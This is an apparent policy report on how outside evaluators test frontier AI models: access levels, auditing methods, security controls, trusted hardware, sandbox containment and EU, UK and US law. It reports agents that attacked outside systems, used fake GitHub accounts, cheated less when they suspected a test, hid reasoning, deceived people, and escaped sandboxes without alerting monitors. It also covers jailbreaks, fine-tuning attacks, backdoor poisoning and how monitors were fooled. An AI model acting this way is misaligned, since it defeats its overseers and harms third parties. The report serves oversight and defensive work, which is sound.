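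The incidents also complicate the idea that risk grows with the depth of access. For the agents at Irregular and AISI to attack outside systems, the evaluators needed only to run the models with their cyber filters off, which the access scale places at AL1, the lowest level. They had not been given the models' weights, activations or permission to fine-tune. Hurel and colleagues were mainly concerned with protecting the developer's model, but the people harmed or targeted in these cases had no part in the tests. A developer could limit evaluators to AL1 to protect its weights and still leave people outside the tests exposed to attack.

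## What is lost when evaluators get too little access?

Keeping outsiders away from a model's internals limits who could steal or sabotage it, but also makes a dangerous ability more likely to go unnoticed until after release. Experiments on openly available models support this concern. There is less evidence on closed frontier models, because nobody appears to have given two teams different levels of access to the same model and compared what they found.

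### Why prompts alone may not be enough

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argued that auditors who can only send prompts and read the answers cannot examine a model rigorously. Their tests can reveal failures but can't rule out others. Suppose an evaluator sends 10,000 prompts and gets no harmful answer. Even if those prompts are a random sample of ordinary use, the true failure rate could be as high as 0.03% (at 95% confidence), or 300 failures per million prompts. Attackers don't choose their prompts at random, so they may succeed much more often.

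The result also depends on which prompts the evaluator thinks of. A developer that knows the test questions can train the model to answer them well and leave the underlying flaw in place. Asking the model to explain its answers doesn't solve this, because its explanations may not match how it reached them.

Some of these objections apply less to AL1, the lowest of the three access levels. In 2024, Casper and colleagues used "black-box" to mean access to queries and answers only. They complained that auditors with such access could not study a model separately from its filters. AL1, which Casper helped define two years later, lets evaluators turn the filters off and read the chain of thought.

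White-box access allows methods that no number of prompts can replace. For example, evaluators can use gradients to find prompts that often look like gibberish and that a human tester would be very unlikely to think of. According to Casper and colleagues, researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by finding such prompts on an openly available model and then trying them on the closed ones. This shows that gradients are powerful, but also that outsiders can sometimes benefit from them without special access.

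Internal access can also provide evidence that a problem is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its users. An evaluator might worry that a model gives different answers to conservatives and liberals. With prompts alone, the evaluator can only collect examples in which the answers look the same. An evaluator who can see the model's internal activations can also train a classifier to predict the user's politics from them. If the classifier fails, the model is less likely to be adjusting its answers to the user's politics, though this isn't proof, since a better classifier might succeed.

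The best experimental support comes from *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025). The researchers attacked models that had been through safety training or "unlearning" (training meant to remove dangerous knowledge), both with prompts and by tampering with the models' weights or activations. Models that were vulnerable to some kinds of tampering also tended to be vulnerable to prompt attacks held back for comparison. Fine-tuning on a few examples gave a cautious estimate of how well those unseen attacks would work. This is useful because evaluators can't test a jailbreak that nobody has invented yet, but they can fine-tune the model and see how much dangerous ability comes back.

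These differences were measured in open models. The same training methods probably leave similar weaknesses in closed models. But a closed product may also have filters, and fine-tuning the model doesn't show whether an attacker could get past them.

Casper and colleagues reviewed other people's experiments rather than running their own comparison. Three of them worked at Apollo Research, which tests models and would benefit from wider access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) takes a more favourable view of black-box testing, treating it as the minimum for an informative audit. The same black-box test works on models of any design, its results reflect how the system behaves in practice, and it carries less risk than deeper access. The paper leaves open when an auditor needs more than black-box access.

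The two positions are compatible because the access an evaluator needs depends on the claim being tested. Prompts may be enough to show that a model can help with a cyberattack, since one convincing success proves it. Showing that the model cannot help, even after determined attackers have worked on it, requires much more access. A developer about to release a model usually wants to make the second kind of claim.

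### What evaluators have been getting

Charnock and colleagues similarly expect AL1, the lowest access level on their scale, to give only basic assurance and reveal mostly obvious weaknesses. AL2 should give better estimates of the most a model can do, and AL3 the most accurate ones. Deeper access could also prevent false alarms, because an evaluator with more information and time can check whether a worrying result was a fluke. These expectations rest on earlier research and expert discussions, not on a trial of the three levels.

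More of one kind of access can partly make up for less of another. Log-probabilities, for example, give a precise result from fewer runs, which helps when time is short. But a hidden backdoor would be very hard to find by prompting, even for an evaluator who had the whole training dataset.

In January 2026, the access that companies had publicly described was mostly black-box, sometimes with the chain of thought. But OpenAI had once let outsiders fine-tune a model and see log-probabilities, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had given the British and US government institutes several versions of their safety classifiers. No company appeared to have told evaluators more about its training data than AL1 requires. Charnock and colleagues relied on public documents, so some evaluators may have had more access than was disclosed.

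Evaluators often had less time than the scale recommends. Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, compared with the 20 business days that AL1 calls for. That is long enough to run the automated tests AISI starts with, but it leaves little time to investigate the results.

In July, some testers were still complaining in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that they were getting days instead of weeks to test models. Researchers often shared a single connection to the model with other testers, and its usage limit prevented large tests. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, attributed these problems to companies giving access voluntarily. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," he said.

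Even with better access, evaluators would still face rising computing bills and the higher cost of building harder tests. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a demanding cyber benchmark would require him to buy details of unpublished software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each.

There is good evidence that testing windows have been short, since Anthropic's own documents record some of them. The claim that longer windows reveal more dangers is very plausible but rests on argument and testimony. A developer could easily check it by asking an evaluator to record its conclusions after one week and again after four.

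*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the documents that developers publish about a model and its tests. The developers had done 68% of them themselves. Some of the outside evaluators received money from developers whose models they helped to test.

### When a model suspects a test

A test of outputs is useful only if the model behaves much the same when nobody is testing it. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, makes that less certain. If a model behaves well only because it suspects it is being tested, its transcript will look as reassuring as that of a model that always behaves well.

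Recent models very often suspect that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技, gave another example from the same research, in which Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

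A model can consider that it may be in a test and then do what it would have done anyway, so the 96% figure does not mean that Mythos 5.2 faked good behaviour in 96% of cases. Anthropic came closer to measuring the effect of this awareness in automated audits, where its investigators examined the model's internal state and a judge model scored how far awareness of the test had shaped a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts passed the threshold, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But Anthropic gave little indication of whether awareness made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

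peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, measured an effect directly. The researcher gave models a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat, then added one line at the start stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

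An evaluator who saw only the labelled version would have underestimated Fable 5.2's cheating by a factor of about five. The researcher calls the work tentative because it took only a couple of days and used one task and one added line, chosen as the most telling from earlier experiments. The work required only permission to send prompts, so evaluators can study some effects of awareness from outside if they can build a test that the model does not recognise. That may be difficult with a model that suspects a test in nearly every case.

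Evaluators who see only a model's behaviour may also be unable to tell why it improved. Models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better in simulated versions of AISI's July test, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about the reason. The newer models may have been trained better, or they may have recognised the test. An evaluator with white-box access could look for the internal pattern that goes with suspecting a test, suppress it and run the task again. If the bad behaviour returned, that would favour the explanation that the models had recognised the test.

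When a model suspects it is being tested, bad behaviour is easier to interpret than good behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. Evaluation awareness therefore casts the most doubt on clean results, which companies want before a launch.

Participants at RUSI's launch event favoured access to the raw chain of thought. This would help with the problem, but the chain of thought is becoming less informative. AISI gave models mathematics problems without letting them write out their working. According to 凤凰网科技, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model managed only 6-minute problems. Recent models are also better at leaving particular things out of their written reasoning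 when researchers tell them to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they knew they were being monitored.

Watching only a model's actions has become less reliable. In AISI's most weakly protected simulated sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempted escapes succeeded without alerting a monitor that saw its actions but not its reasoning, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps.

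*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), the technical paper behind AISI's findings, concludes that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected. This strengthens the case for giving evaluators access to activations, although the tools for interpreting them are imperfect.

### METR's Frontier Risk Report

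The main recent example of deep access is the *Frontier Risk Report*, which METR published in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR use their most capable internal models and see the raw chains of thought. They also gave it non-public information, such as how their staff used AI agents.

METR asked whether agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a small one, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it running if the company seriously tried to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

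The answer combined three lines of inquiry, each of which used some information that outsiders could not normally get:

| Question | What METR found | Evidence that needed the companies' help | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| What could the agents do? | They could finish software projects that take experts days or weeks if progress was easy to check, but were weaker at strategy and stealth | Tests on internal models; details of how staff used agents | Public reports of how AI performs in practice |
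| Would they try to do harm? | They routinely deceived people or exceeded their limits to finish hard tasks, but no known case outside artificial scenarios involved an egregious attempt to gain long-term power | Incidents that companies reported privately; information about training | Published system cards; cheating in METR's own tests |
| Would anyone stop them? | Monitoring their reasoning was likely to work, but existing monitors varied in quality and could fail | Details of model designs; information about the monitors; work inside Anthropic | Tests of models without written reasoning |

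The finding about monitors depended most clearly on access. A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving AI agent, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR concluded that the monitors would be very hard for current models to defeat, because those models had to plan in text that a monitor could read. Access to the model alone would not have revealed this, because the researcher was testing the company's monitoring software.

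METR also needed confidential design details to judge whether reading the models' reasoning was a dependable safeguard. It learned from them that each company's best model could not carry out long chains of step-by-step reasoning without writing them down. GPT-6 Astra came out in September, and its results on mathematics done without written steps suggest that later models can do more reasoning without writing it down. The results show how quickly such a finding can become outdated, though they don't prove METR wrong about the models it examined. METR argues for assessing companies periodically, not only when they release a model.

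METR says the depth of access let it state a limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed. Only METR has assessed how much confidence the access added. Nobody wrote a comparison report using only public information, so it is impossible to say how different the conclusions would have been.

Anthropic's July search missed the transcripts of the fourth intrusion at Irregular. Anthropic later explained that staff came across them in August while assembling records to share with METR. A more careful internal search might also have found them, but staff found them because they were preparing to share records with an outside organization.

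METR's independence has limits. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, from an advocacy newsletter, notes that the companies had no right of approval over the final *Frontier Risk Report*. But they could have refused to take part, and METR acknowledges that companies give it access and free model usage for its research.

### Do companies act on what evaluators find?

Deeper access improves safety only if someone uses the results. In November 2026, Harvard's Belfer Center published *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* by Stephen Casper and three colleagues. They collected 449 public evaluation reports from March 2023 to August 2026 and identified 1,120 separate findings. They classed 211 of these as possible safety hazards under the developers' own published frameworks.

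Of the 211 findings, 179 met the researchers' criteria for significant risk. The researchers found no specific and proportionate public response from the company for 154 of these (86%). Governments or other policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211, and only one of those cases involved binding action.

The 86% of serious findings with no recorded response may include some that companies acted on. A response counted only if it was public, described a specific change such as a new safeguard, and explicitly credited the finding. A quiet fix to a jailbreak would not have counted, and companies sometimes have good reason not to publicize a weakness. The study is strong evidence that outsiders usually can't tell whether a company has acted, but much weaker evidence that companies do nothing.

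Giving evaluators more access may only produce better-documented warnings if a company can receive a worrying result and owe nobody an explanation. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, an essay by a member of the campaign group ControlAI, goes further, arguing that evaluations move the burden of proof away from AI companies and that the evaluators are not truly independent of them. The essay is right that a company should not be able to treat the lack of a damning result as proof of safety, particularly when the company controlled the access. But abandoning outside tests would leave the public with even less evidence.

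### The developers' reply

Developers don't generally reject outside testing. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) says it plays a critical role in safety. The Frontier Model Forum also supports it, but only "where appropriate" and if it is secure. Their case for restricting access deserves to be taken seriously, because the theft of a model's weights could cause the harm that evaluators are trying to prevent. If an evaluator misses a dangerous ability, the developer may still spot misuse after release and tighten the filters or withdraw the model, but nobody can withdraw a stolen copy.

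Small evaluators may be the easiest targets for theft. Even developers could not reach RAND's highest security level in 2024, and a non-profit with a few dozen staff has far less to spend on security than Google. The theft of METR's API key and the unnoticed open connection at Irregular show that evaluators make mistakes. Evaluators also work for competing companies, and Charnock and colleagues, who favour wider access, accept that an evaluator could carry one developer's know-how to another without meaning to.

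Developers can add that their own staff already have white-box access. If those staff run the tests that require it, outside evaluators contribute less than a simple comparison of black-box and white-box methods would suggest.

This is a strong argument against sending copies of the weights to evaluators, but no level of the access scale requires that. It is a reasonable argument for care with activations, detailed test reports and training data. It is a weak argument against longer testing windows or higher usage limits, because these expose hardly anything that the evaluator could not already see. Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 clearly feasible for developers and think existing safeguards can probably handle the remaining risks.

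Casper and colleagues also question whether auditors are the main danger to trade secrets. Rival companies regularly recruit one another's researchers, who take their knowledge with them. The argument that developers can do the deep tests themselves depends on trusting a company that wants to launch its product. The transcripts Anthropic missed show that even a company looking for problems can overlook them.

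Both sides are mostly reasoning about risks rather than measuring them. There is no good estimate of how much an additional evaluator raises the chance of theft, or of how many dangers a closed model's evaluators miss at AL1.

### Is security a pretext?

Some critics suspect that companies use security as a pretext for avoiding scrutiny. Casper and colleagues argue that, unless the law requires otherwise, developers have strong incentives to limit what auditors see. They cite Google's lobbying over a draft of the EU's AI Act in 2021, when it claimed there would "always be better methods" for checking an AI system than direct access to its source code. They call this claim unsubstantiated. The episode predates the current system of testing frontier models and is weak evidence of why companies restrict evaluators now.

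The short testing windows are more suggestive of another motive, since fear of theft does not explain them well. Commercial haste explains them better, and a company in a hurry to launch may have nothing to hide. The companies' recent behaviour also counts against the most cynical view. Four of them opened internal models to METR, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since agreed to work more closely with outside evaluators. These agreements make it harder to argue that deep access is too dangerous in principle, but the companies still chose whom to admit and could have refused.

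*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out that outsiders have no reliable way to judge whether leading developers' claims about safety and security are accurate. When a company turns an evaluator away on security grounds, the evaluator usually can't check whether the risk is real.

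## Which safeguards would make outside access more secure?

Developers can more easily justify refusing access if nobody can tell them how to grant it safely. Hurel and colleagues list about 50 precautions, drawn from published research and the taskforce's discussions. Nearly all of them protect the model from people. The incidents of summer 2026 showed that evaluators also need to prevent the model from harming other people, and the guidance published since then concentrates on that.

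### RUSI's list of controls

The table divides the precautions into three kinds. Technical controls use software or hardware to make an unwanted action difficult. Procedural controls are routines for staff, such as reviewing logs. Contractual controls are promises that can oblige an evaluator to report a breach quickly and give the developer a legal claim afterwards, though they can't stop a dishonest person from copying a file.

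| Risk | Technical | Procedural | Contractual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Watermarked outputs; protected hardware for the weights; environments that block exports | Access only for the agreed evaluation; session logs; staff screening; rules for storing transcripts; limits on API use | Intellectual property clauses; destruction of data |
| Capability reconstruction | Separate compartments; differential privacy; API functions tailored to the task | Need-to-know approval; review of query patterns | Non-compete clauses; ban on collecting outputs for distillation |
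| Jailbreak | Sandboxed fine-tuning; restricted access to the parts used for training on human feedback | Coordinated disclosure; a time limit on testing | Responsible disclosure agreements |
| Weaponisation | Access tiers based on clearance or scope | Vetting; coordinated disclosure of dangerous abilities | Deadline for telling the developer about dangerous abilities; legal protection for good-faith research |
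| Accidental exposure | Protected hardware; tools that detect data leaks; secure handling environments | Security training; rules for unexpected discoveries | Incident notification; joint security standards |
| Credential compromise | Multifactor authentication; hardware keys; minimum permissions | Security training; monitoring for unusual activity | Breach notification; joint standards; a security assessment of the evaluator before access |
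| Access persistence | Automatic expiry of credentials | Regular checks; termination checklists | Expiry clauses; a search for dormant accounts |

Most of these safeguards are routine in other industries, so a company can set up expiring logins and hardware keys without waiting for new research on AI. Hurel and colleagues tie the safeguards to established principles such as least privilege (each account gets only the permissions it needs) and "assume breach" (staff plan as though an intruder is already inside).

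A watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's choice of words that readers don't notice but software can detect. If a rival trained a model on watermarked answers, the pattern might appear in the new model's output and reveal the copying, but only after it had happened.

Differential privacy protects individual records in a dataset by adding random noise to anything released about it. A procedure *M* has this property, with strength *ε*, if for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ in one record, and any set of results *S*,

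*P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S]*

A smaller *ε* means more privacy and more noise. Suppose an evaluator asks how many training documents contain a suspicious phrase. With *ε* = 0.1, a standard method adds noise with a standard deviation of about 14 documents. The evaluator could still tell 250 documents, the number that created a backdoor in Anthropic's poisoning experiment, from none, but could not tell five from none. Differential privacy is also poorly suited to preventing capability reconstruction, because it hides only individual documents, and a rival mostly wants to know the overall training recipe.

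Several other controls make a test less informative. Tight limits on API use make evaluators more likely to miss rare failures. A developer that reviews query patterns also sees the test questions, and could train its next model to do well on them. An overly broad non-compete clause could also be a problem, because the best evaluators work for several rival developers.

Data destruction is the hardest of these to get right. Transcripts of a frontier model's answers are useful for distillation, so a developer has reason to want them deleted. But Anthropic found the January intrusion at Irregular in old transcripts, and AISI could search its earlier runs only because it had kept them. A contract requiring everyone to delete everything after a test would have made both searches impossible. Encrypted storage for a fixed period, with access limited to a few people, seems a better compromise.

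### No row for manipulation and no job for the evaluator alone

RUSI's report has eight categories of risk, but its table of controls covers only seven, leaving out model manipulation. This is a serious omission. Hurel and colleagues rate write access as the most dangerous type, mainly because it allows tampering with the model. A developer who received a request for fine-tuning would find manipulation rated HIGH in the matrix but no controls listed for it.

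Sandboxed fine-tuning, recommended in the jailbreak row, fills part of the gap. The developer can also give the evaluator a separate copy of the model, bar that copy from release, and record every training example. It can calculate a cryptographic hash, which is a short fingerprint of a file, for the release version before and after the engagement. Changing even one weight would change the hash. These are ordinary measures, so the omission looks more like an oversight than a sign that nobody knows what to do.

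The other gap concerns who is responsible for each control. In the executive summary, Hurel and colleagues promise to assign each one to "developers, evaluators or both", but the table's legend has only two entries, developer and joint. They assign eight of the table's 21 groups of controls to the developer, 13 to both parties and none to the evaluator alone.

Only the evaluator can train its own staff, store its transcripts safely and isolate its test network. Hurel and colleagues make the developer responsible for multifactor authentication and hardware keys, but the developer doesn't control the evaluator's email or servers. In March, thieves stole an API key from METR, an evaluator. When responsibility is shared, each side may also assume the other has done the work, which is close to what happened at Irregular. A better table would name one party to carry out each control and the other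 to check it.

### Testing weights that the evaluator cannot copy

The most ambitious safeguard on the list is the trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected part of a processor that hides code and data from whoever operates the machine. RUSI recommends TEEs for access to weights. They are most useful for AL3 work, where the evaluator wants to run its own code on the model's internals and the developer doesn't want to hand over the weights.

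The method depends on remote attestation, by which a chip proves to someone elsewhere what software it is running. An evaluation could go like this:

1. The developer and the evaluator agree on a program that will load the model, run the tests and release certain results. Both inspect the code.
2. Each of them calculates the program's hash, *h*.
3. The machine loads the program into protected memory. The processor encrypts that memory with a key that never leaves the chip, so the machine's owner sees only scrambled data. For a large model, the graphics processors and the connections to them need the same protection.
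4. The program creates a pair of keys. Anyone can use the public key, *K*, to encrypt a message, but only the program can decrypt it.
5. The developer sends a random number, *n*. The chip replies with a signed statement containing the hash of the program it is actually running, the public key and the random number: *Sign(h, K, n)*. The chip's manufacturer vouches for the signature.
6. The developer checks the signature, compares the hash with the agreed one, and uses *n* to confirm that the statement is fresh. If everything matches, it encrypts the weights with *K* and sends them.
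7. The evaluator makes the same checks with its own random number, then sends its test questions, also encrypted.
8. The program runs the tests and releases only the agreed results. When it stops, the chip discards the keys, and any encrypted files left on the machine are useless.

If someone changed the program, perhaps to save a copy of the weights, its hash would change and the developer would not send the weights. The developer also never sees the test questions, so it can't train the model on them. The program can also publish a hash of the weights it loaded. If the developer later proves that its public service runs weights with the same hash, outsiders know that the evaluator tested the same model that the public uses.

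Trials have shown that this works on a small scale. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues described a prototype in *Attestable Audits* (2025), which they used to run common benchmarks on Meta's Llama 3.1. Anyone can download that model, so the trial tested whether the system works but not whether a developer would trust it with something valuable. The slowdown appears modest. Zhu, Yin and colleagues measured it in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024) at less than 7% for most typical queries to a language model, and almost none for larger models and longer texts. The larger burden is probably the time that both sides spend agreeing on the code and inspecting it.

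Chuang, Seto and colleagues showed in *TEE.fail* (2025) that TEEs on current Intel and AMD server processors may not withstand physical tampering. So the hardware is better kept in a guarded data centre that belongs to neither party than in an evaluator's office. Both parties must also trust the chip's manufacturer.

Attestation also proves only which program is running, not that the program is free of mistakes, and a careless agreement about which results to release could expose too much. Releasing every activation and log-probability would give the evaluator plenty of material for distillation, while releasing only a final score would prevent the evaluator from reading the transcripts to find out why the model failed. White-box researchers also tend to work by trial and error, using one surprising result to choose the next experiment. Each new experiment changes the program, so the parties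 would have to approve the code again. If approval took two days, an evaluator with 20 business days could try at most ten versions. A TEE therefore suits a standard benchmark much better than an open-ended search for hidden abilities.

For AL1 and most AL2 work, a TEE adds little protection against theft, because the weights stay on the developer's servers anyway.

### Containing the model

A TEE keeps people from taking the model out, but it doesn't stop an agent inside it from attacking someone else if the program has an internet connection. Preventing such attacks requires different controls, some of which AISI had to develop in a hurry.

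AISI had made three changes by October, with support from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. It described them as the first phase of the work.

The most basic change is to restrict internet access. AISI is now building the fine-grained network controls it already used in other evaluations into its simulated networks, and staff must justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default.

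The new live monitoring is meant to catch what gets past those limits. It can flag or block an action outside the agreed scope while a test is running. The alert in July came only because data was leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. If the agent had used an ordinary connection, staff might have noticed even later.

The last change is to the tests. AISI now checks that each task is correctly specified and that an agent can solve it by the intended route. AISI wrote in August that good containment "should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries," and its test designers assume that a capable model may try to exceed its instructions and limit in advance how far it could get.

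AISI would like others to adopt similar practices. According to its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), rapid progress has outpaced several methods organisations use to manage risk, and dangers now appear while a model is still in development. AISI hopes shared practice could later inform formal standards, but says it is not trying to impose requirements on developers.

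Australia's cyber and signals intelligence agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, published its own guidance on 12 November. *Securing AI testing environments* covers tests in which a model can run code or use tools, credentials or networks, and tests in which someone has weakened its safeguards. That describes both the Irregular and the AISI evaluations. The agency recommends four main actions:

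- Before the test, work out how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions and network access.
- Give it as few permissions as possible, with short-lived credentials that staff can revoke quickly.
- Rehearse an emergency shutdown, and make sure the operators can isolate the systems.
- Fix weaknesses and use the lessons of past incidents to improve later tests.

The Australian agency also warns organisations not to rely solely on prompts or the model's built-in safeguards. The summer's events support this advice. In Irregular's exercise, Claude was told that it had no internet access, but the connection remained open. AISI had not told its agents to avoid deceiving people, because earlier models had not seemed to need the instruction. Such an instruction is worth including, but it does not guarantee that the model will comply.

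The guidance is mainly for senior leaders, such as chief information security officers, and applies to whichever organisation runs the test. It therefore gives evaluators duties of their own, which RUSI's table does not. It doesn't cover agents in everyday use or the theft of model weights, so a developer would need both documents.

Containment can make a test less realistic. A human attacker can search the web for a tool or a description of a flaw, so a model in a sealed network may score lower than it would in a real attack. Evaluators can partly make up for this by putting tools on the network in advance, but they have to guess which ones the model will need. A sealed network may also look artificial, which makes the model more likely to detect that it is being tested. Live monitoring could have a similar effect if the model detects it. These drawbacks don't justify giving open internet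 access to a model that attacks other people's systems, but evaluators should report the restrictions along with the score.

### Three weeks of fine-tuning access

In a hypothetical engagement, an evaluator wants to know whether an attacker could fine-tune an unreleased model to restore hacking abilities that its safety training suppresses. The developer agrees to three weeks of AL2 access, or 15 business days. Charnock and colleagues recommend at least 20 business days for AL2, so the two sides narrow the question to attacks on company networks rather than extend the engagement.

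The developer first vets the evaluator by examining how it stores keys and transcripts, asking about past breaches, and screening the five people who will do the work. The evaluator also asks questions, including who at the developer will be able to read its test material.

They then write down the scope of the evaluator's access. The evaluator may fine-tune one checkpoint through an API, create up to ten modified versions, and see log-probabilities, but may not download weights or access the version the developer is preparing for release. The contract names who will test the network's isolation and who will check that test. It also sets reporting deadlines, such as one hour for a suspected breach and 24 hours for a seriously dangerous ability.

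Each of the five people gets a separate account and a hardware key. Their access tokens expire after 12 hours, and all access ends automatically on day 21. A token stolen at a random moment would work for another six hours on average, compared with ten and a half days if a single token covered the whole engagement. Separate accounts also let the developer see whose login a thief used and block it without cutting off the other four people.

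Before anyone loads the model, the evaluator and then the developer's engineer each try to reach an outside address from inside the practice network. Both attempts should fail. A human tester or an older model solves each task by the intended route to show that the task can be solved. The staff on duty then rehearse a shutdown, including at night if the agents will run at night.

During the first week, the evaluator tests the unmodified checkpoint to get a baseline. In the second, it uploads worked examples of break-ins and starts fine-tuning. The developer would normally filter out such training data, but it has to switch the filter off so that the evaluator tests the model rather than the filter. To compensate, the developer keeps every modified version in a separate store that the release team's software can't read.

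The developer logs who connected, when, and how much they used, and phones the evaluator about unexpected activity, such as a batch of queries at 3 a.m. The evaluator keeps encrypted records of the full prompts and answers. If the developer also wants the full text for security reasons, it can limit access to a small security team that has no part in training. A live monitor pauses any agent run that tries to contact a machine outside the practice network.

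Suppose that on day 16 one modified version proves far more capable than expected. The evaluator stops sharing the result internally, tells the developer within the 24-hour deadline, and asks for another week to check whether the result was a fluke. The developer can agree, but somebody has to approve the extension and issue new credentials rather than leave the old ones active.

On the last day, the tokens expire and the developer closes the accounts, deletes the modified versions and confirms that the hash of the release version has not changed. The evaluator wipes the practice network and moves the transcripts to encrypted storage for an agreed period, perhaps a year. On day 22 someone tries to log in with each old account, which takes a few minutes and is the only direct proof that access has ended.

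These controls slow the evaluator somewhat, but most do not weaken the result. The short window weakens it most, and better security would not require it.

### Would the controls have stopped the known incidents?

Meta could probably have prevented the LLaMA leak by keeping the weights on its own servers and letting researchers work through an API or a trusted execution environment (TEE). Stricter vetting might have made a leak less likely, and a contract might have deterred someone from leaking the weights. Expiring logins would have done nothing once the researchers had copies, and a promise to delete the data would not have stopped a researcher who was willing to break it. But keeping the weights on Meta's servers would have taken away much of the researchers' freedom to experiment. With the files on their own machines, they could change any part of the model and run any experiment without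 asking Meta.

Simpler precautions could have prevented the Irregular intrusions. A single attempt to reach the internet from inside the test environment would have revealed the open connection. Live monitoring of outgoing traffic would probably have exposed it in January, months before anyone noticed. Checking that every task had a solution would have removed one of the pressures on the models, but might not have been enough while the connection was open. The joint security standards RUSI calls for could have helped if they had included a connection test, which RUSI's table doesn't mention. Staff screening, hardware keys and TEEs would have made no difference, because nobody stole anything from the developers.

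AISI's case is harder. Blocking the internet completely would have prevented the attacks on outsiders. A simple list of permitted websites might not have, because the worst of the attacks took place on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code and where an agent might reasonably look for tools. The network would have had to let agents download from GitHub but not create accounts or post there. Live monitoring could have cut the three days of activity to minutes or hours. Correct prompts would have helped in only some of the runs. The virtual machines kept the agents separate from AISI's own systems, and no agent tried to break out of them. Most of RUSI's controls would have been irrelevant, since AISI was a trusted tester using access the developers had granted.

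RUSI's list of safeguards is more effective against the kind of incident it was written for. A forum group got into Claude Mythos Preview through a contractor's login, which apparently worked for more models than the job required. Limiting the account to the required models would have kept out even a worker using their own valid account, which multifactor authentication would not have done. METR's stolen API key did little harm because it had that kind of limit.

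## Who decides what access evaluators get?

Unless a government steps in, the developer of a closed model decides who may test it, how deeply and for how long. According to Hurel and colleagues, the terms go into a contract or a memorandum of understanding, a less formal document that often has no legal force. An evaluator that is refused can test the public version like any other customer but generally has nobody to appeal to.

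The Federation of American Scientists, in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), objects that safety claims still rest entirely on tests by companies or by vendors they select. That is a slight overstatement, because government institutes also test models, though they too mostly depend on the companies' consent. The Federation proposes a clearinghouse to accredit and fund evaluators. This would make evaluators less dependent on developers for money, but someone would still have to get developers to give them access to the models.

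As of December 2026, the EU, Britain and the US differ in what the government can demand. None of them gives private evaluators a general right to test a closed model:

| | What the government can compel | What is voluntary | How a private evaluator gets in |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Information about general-purpose models, and access to test them | Signing the Code of Practice | By agreement with the developer, or as an expert the AI Office appoints |
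| UK | Nothing specific to AISI's testing | All of AISI's tests | By agreement with the developer |
| US (federal) | An end to foreigners' access, through export controls | Tests by federal agencies, including early access | By agreement with the developer |

### The EU can demand access for itself

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, contains the strongest access powers of the three. It covers both finished AI systems and the models underneath them. Companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe must evaluate any that pose "systemic risk", including by attacking them as an adversary would. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

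Under Article 91, the European Commission can demand documents and other information from the developer. If these do not show whether the developer is complying, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets its AI Office test the model. The AI Office can appoint independent experts to do the testing. It can ask for source code and for access through an API or other technical means.

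Developers of new models have had to meet the model-level duties since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for withholding access.

These powers help the regulator more than they help evaluators. METR or Apollo Research could use Article 92 only if the AI Office appointed them. In RUSI's June commentary, Hurel wrote that developers are reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator. Their reluctance is understandable, since anything the office finds could become evidence against them. Developers may be more willing to give access to a private evaluator, which is less threatening, but they then keep more control over what happens to the findings.

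The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, says more about private evaluators. Companies can choose to follow it to show that they comply with the Act. Hurel and colleagues quote its commitment to give independent evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources". Where appropriate, this includes access to a model's internals and to versions without safeguards.

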